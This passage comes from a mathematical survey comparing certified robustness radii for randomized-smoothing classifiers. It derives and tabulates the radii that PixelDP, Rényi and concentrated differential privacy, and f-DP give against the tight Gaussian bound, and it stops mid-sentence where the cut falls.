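Gaussian noise satisfies many pairs (ε, δ) at once, and the certificate may use any of them. For each ε, the best choice is the largest δ that the robustness condition permits, namely $(p_A-e^{2\varepsilon}p_B)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. Substituting it leaves a maximum over one variable, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* derives in an appendix:

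$$r=\max_{\varepsilon}\;\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln\dfrac{1.25\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})}{p_A-e^{2\varepsilon}p_B}}}\,,$$

where ε runs from 0 to 1, or to ½ ln($p_A/p_B$) if that is smaller. The table gives the radius in the running example. The last row shows what happens if one insists on a δ suited to databases.

| ε | δ | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.17σ |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.32σ |
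| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45σ |
| 1 | 0.25 | **0.55σ** |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.21σ |

The best ε is the largest one the calibration allows. Beyond that limit, the formula keeps rising to about 0.80σ near ε = 2, but the theorem does not cover that range. The limit may not matter for a less confident classifier. For example, with $p_A$ = 0.80 and $p_B$ = 0.20, the best ε is about 0.6 and the radius is 0.24σ.

### Noise inside the network

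PixelDP can also add the noise to the output of the first layer or layers instead of to the image. The certificate then needs a bound on how much those layers can magnify a perturbation.

Write g for the part before the noise. Its sensitivity s is the most its output can move per unit of change in the input:

$$s_{p\to q}=\max_{x\neq x'}\frac{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_q}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_p}.$$

A perturbation of ℓp norm r moves the centre of the noise by at most $s_{p\to q}\,r$ in the ℓq norm, so the radius in the input space is the radius at the noise layer divided by $s_{p\to q}$. Laplace noise uses q = 1 and Gaussian noise uses q = 2. A single type of noise can certify several norms because the attacker's norm determines p.

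If g is a linear layer z = Wx with n inputs and m outputs, its sensitivity is a norm of the matrix W. The last column of the table gives the sensitivity of a toy layer that outputs the sum and difference of two pixels.

| Perturbation in | Noise | Sensitivity | How training holds it at 1 | Toy layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Laplace | Largest ℓ1 norm of a column of W | Normalise the columns | 2 |
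| ℓ1 | Gaussian | Largest ℓ2 norm of a column | Normalise the columns | 1.41 |
| ℓ2 | Gaussian | Largest singular value | Project W after every gradient step | 1.41 |
| ℓ∞ | Gaussian | At most √n times the largest singular value, or √m times the largest ℓ1 norm of a row | Only the singular value or row norm, by projecting W or normalising its rows | At most 2, or at most 2.83 |

The columns matter for ℓ1 perturbations because an attacker limited to a given ℓ1 size does best by changing only the pixel whose column is longest. Changing several pixels instead produces a weighted average of their columns, which cannot be longer than the longest of them. The same rules apply to convolutions because they are also linear.

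Training has to control the sensitivity, or it would undo the defence. Multiplying W by 10 makes the noise ten times smaller relative to the signal. This helps accuracy, so gradient descent tends to scale W up, but it also divides the certified radius by 10. Noise added directly to the image does not have this problem, because the identity map has sensitivity 1 for both the ℓ1 and the ℓ2 norm and training cannot change it.

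One can also add the noise deeper in the network. The sensitivity of two consecutive layers is at most the product of their sensitivities, and a ReLU, the activation that sets negative values to zero, has sensitivity 1. But this bound gets looser with every layer, and some popular components, such as batch normalisation, do not seem to allow a useful bound. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early. They also had to remove per-image standardisation from some of their networks, because its sensitivity depended on the input.

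For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they avoided the problem by adding the noise inside a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. They placed the autoencoder in front of Inception, a large classifier that others had already trained, and fine-tuned Inception for 20,000 steps with the autoencoder's weights fixed. Inception's structure did not have to change, and the certificate covers the combined network.

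The ℓ∞ certificates are much weaker. Computing $s_{\infty\to2}$ exactly is hard in general, so the table gives only upper bounds. Even where the exact value is known, it is large. For Gaussian noise added to the image itself, it is √d, because changing all d numbers by 0.01 produces a change with ℓ2 norm 0.01√d. For a 32-by-32 colour image, √d is 55.4, so the running example's ℓ2 radius of 0.55σ becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.010σ. With pixel intensities between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.25, that is 0.0025, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 intensity levels.

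Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, earlier certified defences had reached an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. To match this through the ℓ2 norm, PixelDP would have needed an ℓ2 radius of 2.8, which they say is an order of magnitude larger than it could achieve.

### Where the radius is lost

A radius of 0.55σ is small in both the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, where the tight radius is 2.33σ. Zheng and colleagues remark that most later frameworks are more relaxed than PixelDP and therefore certify larger radii. That describes the later work correctly, but PixelDP loses most of the radius through its calibration and the way it applies the inequality to the top label, rather than through the definition of (ε, δ)-DP.

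Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, find two sources of slack in the classical calibration. First, its proof requires that the privacy loss exceed ε with probability at most δ, which is sufficient but not necessary for (ε, δ)-DP, as Canonne (2021) also points out in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* Second, the proof replaces the Gaussian tail probability with a simpler upper bound.

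Both steps are loose at the values of δ that matter here. At a distance of 0.55σ and with ε = 1, the formula requires δ = 0.246, but the privacy loss exceeds 1 with probability only 0.064, and the smallest δ for which the definition holds is 0.013. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.246, Balle and Wang's exact condition would certify a distance of 1.31σ.

The restriction to ε ≤ 1 also keeps PixelDP's radius from exceeding 0.57σ, even when the base classifier returns the same label on practically every noisy copy, whereas the tight radius grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1 and $p_B$ approaches 0. The restriction can't simply be dropped. Balle and Wang prove that, unless δ is close to ½ or larger, Gaussian noise can satisfy (ε, δ)-DP only up to a distance of σ√(2ε). The distance given by the classical formula grows in proportion to ε, so it exceeds this limit when ε is large enough. For δ = 0.05,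 the formula becomes false by the time ε reaches about 12.9, if not earlier.

The other loss would remain even with an exact calibration. PixelDP's condition uses a single positive ε to bound A from below and B from above. The lower bound on A, $e^{-\varepsilon}(p_A-\delta)$, cannot exceed $e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is 0.37 at ε = 1, however confident the classifier is. In the running example, the two bounds meet when A and B are both 0.27, which is impossible with two labels, as was the corresponding case for pure DP.

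As with pure DP, the remedy is to apply the inequality to the event "any label but A":

$$1-p'_A\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p_A)+\delta .$$

Solving this for $p_A$ gives

$$p_A\le e^{-\varepsilon}p'_A+\bar\delta,\qquad \bar\delta=1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta).$$

This is the inequality for approximate DP again, with −ε in place of ε and a larger allowance, so using the complement for the top label amounts to using a negative ε. Privacy engineers have no reason to consider negative values, because the allowance is too large for privacy. At ε = −1, it is at least 0.63 even when δ = 0. For an event of probability 0.99, however, such an allowance still leaves a useful bound, usually a better one than any positive ε gives.

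Combining this lower bound on A with the old upper bound on B gives the complement condition for approximate DP:

$$e^{\varepsilon}(1-p_A+p_B)+2\delta<1 .$$

With δ = 0, this condition is the complement condition for pure DP. In the running example with ε = 1, it allows δ up to 0.473 instead of 0.246, and the classical calibration then gives a radius of 0.72σ instead of 0.55σ. Gaussian noise also satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs at any given distance, so a certificate can use one pair to limit how far A falls and a different pair to limit how far B rises.

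## How do Rényi and concentrated differential privacy give a radius?

Rényi differential privacy limits an average of the likelihood ratio rather than its maximum, so the rare outputs where the Gaussian ratio is very large add very little. Gaussian noise therefore satisfies the definition at every finite order, without a δ to tune. Li and colleagues derived a certified radius this way soon after PixelDP appeared. In the running example, their radius is about 1.91σ, compared with 0.55σ for PixelDP and 2.33σ for the tight radius.

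### The least divergence that changes the label

Let P be the list of label probabilities at the clean input and Q the list at the perturbed input. By post-processing, Q can be no further from P than the shifted noise is from the original noise. To get a certificate, we need to know how far Q has to be from P before its top label can be anything other than A. The quantity to minimise is

$$D_\alpha(Q\Vert P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i q_i^{\alpha}\,p_i^{1-\alpha}.$$

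For α > 1, this amounts to minimising the sum, which is convex in Q and smallest at Q = P, where A is the most likely label. If another label is more likely than A under Q, moving Q in a straight line towards P lowers the sum, and the other label stays more likely until the two are equal. The minimising Q therefore has a tie for the most likely label. The tie is between A and the runner-up B, because the probability of any less likely label would have to grow by a larger factor to equal A's.

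Call the tied probability q. The cheapest way to treat the remaining labels, which have total clean probability $1-p_A-p_B$, is to multiply them all by a common factor u, since changing their proportions would add to the sum without helping B. This leaves

$$q^{\alpha}\left(p_A^{1-\alpha}+p_B^{1-\alpha}\right)+u^{\alpha}(1-p_A-p_B).$$

Now let M be the power mean of $p_A$ and $p_B$ of order 1 − α:

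$$M=\left(\frac{p_A^{1-\alpha}+p_B^{1-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

The first term becomes $2q^{\alpha}M^{1-\alpha}$, which is what it would be if A and B both had clean probability M. In that case they would already be tied, and the cheapest choice would be to scale them by the same factor as everything else, so q = uM. The new probabilities must add up to 1, which gives u = 1/(1 − $p_A$ − $p_B$ + 2M). The sum then equals $u^{\alpha-1}$ and the divergence is ln u. The least divergence at which the label can change is therefore

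$$D^*_\alpha=-\ln\left(1-p_A-p_B+2M\right).$$

Li and colleagues derive this result with Lagrange multipliers. The intermediate formulas in their printed proof have a minus sign in front of 2M where there should be a plus, but the lemma is correct.

At order 2, M is the harmonic mean. In the running example it is 0.0198, so $D^*_2$ = −ln 0.0396, or 3.23. We can check this directly, because the only possible tie between two labels is (½, ½). The sum in the Rényi divergence is then 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01 = 25.25, whose logarithm is 3.23. B contributes 25 of the 25.25, because its probability has grown fifty-fold, from 0.01 to ½.

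The order of the two distributions matters. The formula gives the smallest divergence of the perturbed distribution from the clean one, and Rose and Oprea use the same order in their constraints. Zheng and colleagues print the lemma with the arguments swapped, which makes it false. In the running example, $D_2(P\Vert Q)$ at the tie is only 0.67, well below the 3.23 that the swapped lemma would require. The swapped divergence is small because it gives most weight to A, whose probability has only halved. A different formula could turn this divergence into a valid certificate, but for Gaussian noise the radius would be at most 1.13σ.

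The misprint does not affect Zheng and colleagues' theorems, because their definition of robustness bounds the divergence between any two inputs within distance r of each other, which covers both orders of the inputs. For Gaussian and Laplace noise, the divergence is the same in either order.

### The radius for Gaussian noise

Let r be the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. Under the noise centred at x, the log of the ratio between the shifted density and the original one has a normal distribution with mean −r²/(2σ²) and variance r²/σ². The α-th moment of the ratio is then exp(α(α − 1)r²/(2σ²)), and the divergence is

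$$D_\alpha=\frac{\alpha r^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The label is safe if this is below $D^*_\alpha$ for at least one order. Since Gaussian noise has a finite divergence at every order, one can choose whichever order certifies most for the image at hand:

$$r=\sigma\,\sup_{\alpha>1}\sqrt{\frac{2D^*_\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

The table gives the values for the running example.

| Order α | Least divergence $D^*_\alpha$ | Certified ℓ2 radius |
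|---|---|---|
| Approaching 1 | 1.61 | 1.80σ |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 1.85σ |
| 1.4 | 2.55 | **1.91σ** |
| 2 | 3.23 | 1.80σ |
| 3 | 3.57 | 1.54σ |
| 10 | 3.84 | 0.88σ |
| Infinite | 3.91 | 0 |

A higher order gives more weight to B's fifty-fold growth, which raises $D^*_\alpha$, the divergence needed to change the label. But $D^*_\alpha$ cannot exceed ln 50, while the divergence of Gaussian noise grows in proportion to α, so the best order is fairly low. At infinite order, RDP becomes pure DP, which certifies no radius for Gaussian noise.

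The choice of order doesn't need much care. Any order between 1 and 2 gives at least 94 per cent of the best radius in this example, and two simple formulas are available for anyone who would rather not optimise. As α approaches 1, M becomes the geometric mean and the radius is

$$r=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)}.$$

With only two labels, this equals the radius at order 2, which is $\sigma\sqrt{-\ln(4p_Ap_B)}$.

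Both expressions grow without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1 and $p_B$ approaches 0, whereas the classical calibration keeps PixelDP's radius below 0.57σ. Li and colleagues compared their radius with PixelDP's on a grid of values for $p_A$ and $p_B$, searching for the best ε and δ for PixelDP at each point. Their radius was larger throughout, and more than twice as large where the two probabilities were far apart.

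When more than two labels have some probability, it pays to estimate $p_B$ instead of setting it to $1-p_A$.

| $p_A$ | $p_B$ | Best order | Radius with this $p_B$ | Radius with $1-p_A$ in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 1.91σ | 1.91σ |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.25σ | 1.03σ |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.62σ | 1.03σ |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | Approaching 1 | 0.96σ | None |

In the last row, half the probability belongs to labels other than A and B. A low order suits this case because it accounts for both the fall in A's probability and the rise in B's.

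### One parameter for every order

A zCDP guarantee replaces the whole Rényi curve with a single number ρ. Zheng and colleagues, studying robustness, arrive at the same number and call it the "maximal relative Rényi divergence". A mechanism is robust by their definition if it satisfies zCDP when inputs within distance r count as neighbours.

Their Theorem 4.2 turns such a guarantee into a certificate. The label cannot change as long as ρ is below

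$$\rho^*=\sup_{\alpha>1}\frac{D^*_\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The divergence of order α is at most ρα, so it is less than $D^*_\alpha$ whenever $D^*_\alpha/\alpha$ exceeds ρ. In the running example, ρ* = 2.55/1.4 ≈ 1.82.

For Gaussian noise, ρ is r²/(2σ²), so the certified radius is $\sigma\sqrt{2\rho^*}$. Zheng and colleagues point out that this matches the formula of Li and colleagues. zCDP loses no precision here because the Rényi curve of Gaussian noise is already a straight line through the origin.

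The square root reflects the way zCDP guarantees weaken with distance. Under pure DP, ε grows linearly with the number of steps between two inputs. Under zCDP, ρ grows with the square of that number, a rule that Bun and Steinke gave for groups of people in a database. It follows from a substitute for the triangle inequality, which Rényi divergences do not satisfy in its ordinary form. For three distributions P, W and Q, Hölder's inequality gives

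$$D_\alpha(P\Vert Q)\le\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha-1}\,D_{2\alpha-1}(P\Vert W)+D_{2\alpha}(W\Vert Q).$$

Suppose W belongs to an input halfway between the other two, one step from each. If the mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP for single steps, the first divergence on the right is at most ρ(2α − 1) and the second is at most 2ρα. The right-hand side is then at most 4ρα, so doubling the distance raises the zCDP parameter from ρ to 4ρ. The factor of four arises because there are two steps, and the divergence for each is taken at about twice the order, where the bound is about twice as large. In the same way, a chain of r steps gives r²ρ.

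A guarantee at a single Rényi order α cannot be chained like this, because the inequality requires bounds at orders above α, and a bound at order α does not imply them.

For Gaussian noise, the quadratic rule matches the direct calculation, since ρ is 1/(2σ²) at distance 1 and r²/(2σ²) at distance r. Group privacy therefore doesn't loosen the privacy bound for Gaussian noise under zCDP, just as it doesn't for Laplace noise under pure DP. But higher classifier confidence increases the Gaussian radius by a smaller factor than the Laplace radius. With two labels, if $p_A$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the Laplace radius from pure DP rises from 3.91b to 8.52b, and the Gaussian radius from zCDP rises from 1.91σ to 3.14σ.

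### The cost of converting to approximate DP

Theorem 4.1 of Zheng and colleagues connects their definition to PixelDP using Bun and Steinke's conversion from zCDP to approximate DP, applied to balls of inputs instead of databases. Any noise with a bound on ρ therefore also has a PixelDP certificate, but using that certificate loses most of the radius.

In the running example, the largest ρ for which some δ satisfies PixelDP's robustness condition is 0.26, reached at about ε = 2.0 and δ = 0.05. This gives a radius of 0.72σ. Certifying the label directly from ρ, without converting to ε and δ, gives 1.91σ for the same noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$.

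Part of this loss comes from the conversion and part from PixelDP's condition. At a distance of 0.72σ and with ε = 2, Gaussian noise satisfies approximate DP with δ of about 0.0015, so the conversion overstates δ by a factor of about 35. Replacing PixelDP's condition with the complement condition for approximate DP raises the radius to 1.37σ, which is still well short of the direct route's radius. A privacy library that tracks a mechanism's Rényi curve but reports only a final (ε, δ) pair would therefore discard information that a certificate could use.

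### When the full Rényi curve certifies more

For noise whose Rényi curve is not a straight line through the origin, the choice between RDP and zCDP affects the radius. Laplace noise is the main example. If one number in the input shifts by t times the scale b, the divergence is

$$D_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{(\alpha-1)\,e^{-\alpha t}+\alpha\,e^{(\alpha-1)t}}{2\alpha-1}.$$

Li and colleagues write this formula with ‖Δ‖₁/b in place of t, which is exact only when a single pixel changes. Rényi divergences add up over independent coordinates, and the formula is convex in t and zero at t = 0, so splitting the same ℓ1 change between several pixels cannot increase the total. Their formula is therefore an upper bound for any number of changed pixels.

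As α grows, this curve levels off at t, while the zCDP bound continues to rise in a straight line. How much this costs depends on where the line has to sit. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, proved that the smallest valid ρ for the Laplace mechanism is

$$\rho=\varepsilon+e^{-\varepsilon}-1,$$

where ε is its pure DP parameter, here ‖Δ‖₁/b. Another researcher had conjectured the formula in 2022. The value is the limit of the Rényi divergence as α approaches 1, so the zCDP line meets the true curve at order 1 and lies above it everywhere else.

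Setting this ρ equal to 1.82 gives a radius of 2.76b in the running example. At that distance, the zCDP line is at 2.55 at order 1.4, which equals $D^*_{1.4}$, so zCDP cannot certify a larger radius. The true divergence at order 1.4 is only 2.13. At order 10, the line is at 18.2, but the true divergence is 2.69, which is below the $D^*_{10}$ of 3.84. The label is therefore still quite safe at 2.76b, and we can prove it with the Rényi curve.

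| What one knows about the Laplace noise | Certified ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|
| Rényi divergence at all orders | 3.91b |
| Rényi divergence at order 2 only | 3.63b |
| Smallest ρ for Laplace noise, $\varepsilon+e^{-\varepsilon}-1$ | 2.76b |
| Smallest ρ valid for every ε-DP mechanism, $\varepsilon\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ | 2.25b |
| Bun and Steinke's general bound, ε²/2 | 1.91b |

Harrison and Manurangsi credit the fourth row's formula to Steinke, who found that randomized response is the worst case. For the survey respondent with ε = ln 3, the formula gives the 0.55 in the earlier table. Using the third row instead of the last increases the radius by 45 per cent without changing the classifier or the noise. Anyone using zCDP for certification should therefore calculate ρ for the actual noise instead of converting from ε.

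The quadratic group privacy rule also overestimates ρ for Laplace noise. The exact ρ is 0.37 at an ℓ1 distance of b, so the rule gives 1.47 at a distance of 2b. The exact value there is 1.14, because ρ grows almost linearly once the two noise distributions are far apart.

The 3.91b in the first row is the limit as α → ∞, which recovers the complement condition for pure DP. A power mean of very negative order is close to its smallest entry, so M tends to $p_B$ and $D^*_\alpha$ tends to $-\ln(1-p_A+p_B)$. With two labels this radius is tight, so no finite order can do better.

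With more labels, the lemma can certify less than pure DP does. For $p_A$ = 0.50 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the lemma gives a radius of 0.67b in the infinite-order limit and about 1.14b at the best finite order. The ratio condition gives 1.96b because it uses the ε-DP inequality in both directions, whereas the lemma bounds only the divergence of the perturbed distribution from the clean one. The Rényi curve at all orders also implies the two-way inequality, since its limit in both directions is ε-DP, but the lemma doesn't use this.

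For uniform noise, every Rényi divergence of order above 1 is infinite after any shift, so RDP and zCDP give no certified radius. The lemma also holds for orders between 0 and 1, which neither privacy definition covers. With the divergence that Rose and Oprea list for uniform noise, the lemma gives an ℓ1 radius of about 0.48λ at order 0.6 in the running example, about half the tight radius.

### Why closeness alone does not fix the label

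Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence between Rényi privacy and robustness follows directly from their definitions. It applies to almost every input in the data distribution, and a more general version of their robustness definition allows a stated fraction of inputs to fail.

The equivalence is useful for transferring methods, but it concerns only how close the output distributions are, and the lemma shows that closeness alone may not determine whether the label changes. With a bound of ε = 0.1 at order 2, clean probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 leave the label safe by a wide margin, because changing it requires a divergence of at least 3.23. If the clean probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, a shift to 0.49 and 0.51 changes the label with a divergence of only 0.0016. A large divergence can also be harmless. Moving from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.99 and 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.65,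 but only increases the probability of the same label.

The two ideas coincide for a deterministic classifier. It returns one label with probability 1, so the Rényi divergence between its outputs at two inputs is zero if the labels agree and infinite if they differ. The smoothed classifier is also deterministic if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known exactly, so it might seem that the equivalence could be applied to it directly, without the lemma.

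This doesn't work, because post-processing covers only what one can compute from a single noisy output. The smoothed classifier returns the most likely label over all draws of the noise, so its label depends on the whole distribution. Its guarantee has to come from comparing the noise's divergence with $D^*_\alpha$, which requires $p_A$ and $p_B$.

The definition doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A classifier that picks a label at random, whatever the input, satisfies it with ε = 0. A longer paper from the same research group, *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), treats accuracy under attack separately. It proves that noise from the exponential family of distributions, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, gives robustness in the divergence sense. Its experiments show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that depends on the amount of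 noise.

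## How close do these radii come to the best possible?

For Gaussian noise, the best possible radius has a closed form. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained it by treating the classifier as a statistical test, without using any privacy definition:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius in the running example is 2.33σ. The Rényi radius is 82 per cent of this and PixelDP's is 24 per cent. A definition of privacy can also give the full 2.33σ, but only if it keeps more information about the noise.

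### The worst classifier is a half-space

For a perturbation Δ of ℓ2 norm r, P and Q denote the noise distributions centred at x and x + Δ. The region where the base classifier returns A has probability $p_A$ under P. We want the region with the smallest probability under Q among all regions with probability $p_A$ under P.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on hypothesis tests from 1933, identifies it. Let H be the set of points where the likelihood ratio Q/P is at most k, with k chosen so that P(H) = $p_A$. Let S be any other set with P(S) ≥ $p_A$. The part of S outside H then has at least as much clean probability as the part of H outside S. Since the ratio is above k outside H and at most k inside it,

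$$Q(S\setminus H)\;\ge\;k\,P(S\setminus H)\;\ge\;k\,P(H\setminus S)\;\ge\;Q(H\setminus S).$$

Adding the part that S and H share gives Q(S) ≥ Q(H), so no region does worse than H.

For Gaussian noise, the log of the ratio is a linear function of Δ·(z − x). H is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundary is perpendicular to Δ. Only the position of the noisy input along Δ matters, which reduces a problem in d dimensions to one dimension. Measured from x in units of σ, this position is a standard normal variable under P and has mean r/σ under Q. H covers positions up to Φ⁻¹($p_A$), so the probability of A can fall to

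$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac r\sigma\right)$$

but no further. By the same argument in reverse, the probability of B can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹($p_B$) + r/σ). A stays ahead while the lower limit for A exceeds the upper limit for B, and solving for r gives the formula above. In the running example, A keeps a probability of at least 0.63 at a distance of 2σ.

Moving the input by r changes Φ⁻¹ of any label's probability by at most r/σ, and the whole argument reduces to this rule. Cohen and colleagues credit this more general form to two later papers.

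A single classifier can also attain the limits for A and B at the same time. It returns A on the near half-space, B on a half-space at the far end, and other labels in between. The two half-spaces do not overlap because $p_A+p_B$ is at most 1.

Therefore, for every perturbation longer than $r$, there is a base classifier with the stated $p_A$ and $p_B$ whose smoothed label changes under that perturbation, so a certificate based only on these two numbers cannot cover any point outside the ball.

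The Rényi radius is about as close to this limit when more than two labels have nonzero probability as when only two do. For $p_A$ = 0.90 and $p_B$ = 0.05, the Rényi radius is 1.25σ and the tight radius is 1.46σ. For $p_A$ = 0.50 and $p_B$ = 0.01, they are 0.96σ and 1.16σ.

### What "tight" does not promise

A tight certificate gives the largest radius that can be proved from $p_A$, $p_B$ and the noise alone. If the network's decision region is very different from a half-space, its label may stay the same well beyond $r$, and further measurements can prove some of this extra robustness.

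*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2020) computes the radius from both $p_A$ and the gradient of the smoothed classifier's probabilities at x. Among all base classifiers with a given $p_A$, the half-space makes the probability of A change fastest as x moves. If the measured gradient is smaller than a half-space would give, the base classifier cannot be a half-space, and the worst remaining case allows a larger radius. The resulting ℓ2 radius is always at least the one from $p_A$ alone, and equals it only if the classifier is linear.

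The gain can be large when the gradient is zero. The worst region for A is then a slab between two parallel planes equidistant from x. With two labels, the equations for this case give a radius of 2.58σ instead of 2.33σ at $p_A$ = 0.99, and 0.98σ instead of 0.52σ at $p_A$ = 0.70.

For a linear classifier, the certified ball cannot be larger, because it already touches the decision boundary. But knowing the gradient is enough to infer that the classifier is linear, which extends the certified region from the ball to the entire half-space. The ball can therefore be a vanishingly small part of the region where the label stays the same.

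In principle one could also use the second and higher derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives at x together determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere, so someone who knew them could work out exactly where A keeps more than half the probability. Nobody can measure them all, and the obvious estimators need a prohibitive number of noisy copies even for the gradient, so the paper designs better ones. Its improvements in the general ℓ2 radius on real images are also fairly small. The tight radius for $p_A$ and $p_B$ therefore remains a sensible standard for comparing privacy definitions, all of which use the same two numbers.

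### The same radius from a privacy definition

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that the privacy route gives the same tight radius as Cohen and colleagues' result if one starts from f-DP, a definition that Dong, Roth and Su introduced in 2019. Before their paper, the privacy route had looked for some years like a looser first attempt.

f-DP bounds the trade-off curve, which appeared above for Laplace noise and gives the lowest miss rate of any test between P and Q at each false-alarm rate a:

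$$T_{P,Q}(a)=\inf\{\,1-Q(S)\;:\;P(S)=a\,\},$$

where S is the set of outputs on which the test answers "Q". (Strictly, tests may also use randomness, which makes no difference for continuous noise.) If P and Q are identical, no test beats guessing, and the curve is the straight line 1 − a. The lower the curve, the easier it is to tell them apart. A mechanism satisfies f-DP if the curve for every pair of neighbouring inputs lies on or above a stated curve f. Since f already stands for the base classifier here, the stated curve will be T.

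For Gaussian noise and inputs at distance r, the curve comes straight from the half-space calculation:

$$G_\mu(a)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\mu\right),\qquad \mu=\frac r\sigma .$$

A mechanism satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ if its curves all lie on or above $G_\mu$. Telling its neighbouring inputs apart is then at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal variable with variance 1 has mean 0 or μ. At μ = 1, for example, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate misses at least 74 per cent of the time.

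Proposition 2.1 of Lyu and colleagues turns any trade-off curve into a certificate. Consider the test that answers "Q" whenever the classifier returns anything but A. Its false-alarm rate is $1-p_A$ and its miss rate is $p'_A$, the probability of A at the perturbed input, so $p'_A\ge T(1-p_A)$. Now consider the test that answers "Q" whenever the classifier returns a rival label c. Its false-alarm rate is at most $p_B$ and its miss rate is $1-p'_c$, so $p'_c\le 1-T(p_B)$. The label is safe if

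$$T(1-p_A)>1-T(p_B).$$

The proposition also allows equality, so a tie is possible. Substituting $G_{r/\sigma}$ for T gives the two limits from the half-space argument, which yield the radius of Cohen and colleagues (Corollary 2.2). The label is safe when μ < (Φ⁻¹($p_A$) − Φ⁻¹($p_B$))/2. This holds for any mechanism that satisfies Gaussian differential privacy, even if its noise is not Gaussian.

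*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) argues that f-DP mainly reformulates the certification problem, since finding the curve T still takes the Neyman–Pearson lemma. That is true when Gaussian noise is added only once, and Lyu and colleagues themselves present the corollary as a new proof of a known result. The reformulation becomes useful when a classifier adds noise in several steps, because f-DP has rules for combining them. It also shows that a privacy guarantee need not be loose as a certificate.

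### How much of the curve the weaker definitions keep

Every other definition in this comparison also implies a trade-off curve, which is the lowest curve its guarantee allows. For (ε, δ)-DP, the curve consists of straight lines because the definition limits how far Q(S) can exceed a multiple of P(S). For a Rényi guarantee, the divergence bound also holds, by post-processing, for the two outcomes of the test. These outcomes have probabilities a and 1 − a under P, and 1 − m and m under Q, where m is the miss rate.

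The last column of the table shows the probability that each curve guarantees for A in the running example when the attacker moves the input by 1.5σ. The false-alarm rate is then 0.01.

| Guarantee | Lowest miss rate m it allows at false-alarm rate a | A's probability at 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|
| Pure, ε-DP | $\max\{0,\;1-e^{\varepsilon}a,\;e^{-\varepsilon}(1-a)\}$ | 0 |
| One pair, (1, 0.32)-DP | $\max\{0,\;1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}a,\;e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-a)\}$ | 0.65 |
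| Rényi divergence at every order α > 1 | Smallest m with $(1-m)^{\alpha}a^{1-\alpha}+m^{\alpha}(1-a)^{1-\alpha}\le e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha}$ for all α | 0.70 |
| Gaussian DP, μ = 1.5 | $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\mu)$ | 0.80 |

As ε grows, the curve in the first row approaches zero at every positive false-alarm rate. Gaussian noise would need an infinite ε, so pure DP cannot certify any positive radius for it.

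A single (ε, δ) pair retains only two tangent lines to the Gaussian curve. With ε = 1 and the smallest valid δ, which is 0.32, the lines touch the curve at false-alarm rates of 0.08 and 0.47 and lie below it elsewhere. The running example uses the curve at a rate of 0.01, well to the left of both points. PixelDP also uses only the flatter line for A, which gives 0.25 instead of the 0.65 given by the steeper line.

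The Rényi curve lies below the Gaussian one at every false-alarm rate strictly between 0 and 1. The exact Rényi divergences at all orders amount to the moments of the likelihood ratio, which for Gaussian noise describe it completely, but a privacy guarantee only bounds the divergences from above, and other pairs of distributions satisfy the same bounds. For example, moving the label probabilities from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.5 and 0.5 violates none of the Rényi bounds for a shift of 1.91σ. No base classifier could produce that change, since a Gaussian shift of 1.91σ leaves A with a probability of at least 0.66. The Rényi certificate still cannot extend past 1.91σ, because the Rényi bounds allow the change.

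### Rebuilding the curve from the privacy profile

A convex curve is the upper envelope of its tangents, and each (ε, δ) pair supplies tangents, so using every pair at once should recover the whole curve. The privacy profile δ(ε) lists those pairs. For Gaussian noise and inputs at distance r it is

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{r}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{r}\right),$$

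a formula that Rose and Oprea give in the language of hockey-stick divergences. Theorem 4.3 of Saxena and colleagues converts the profile into the best trade-off curve for the mechanism:

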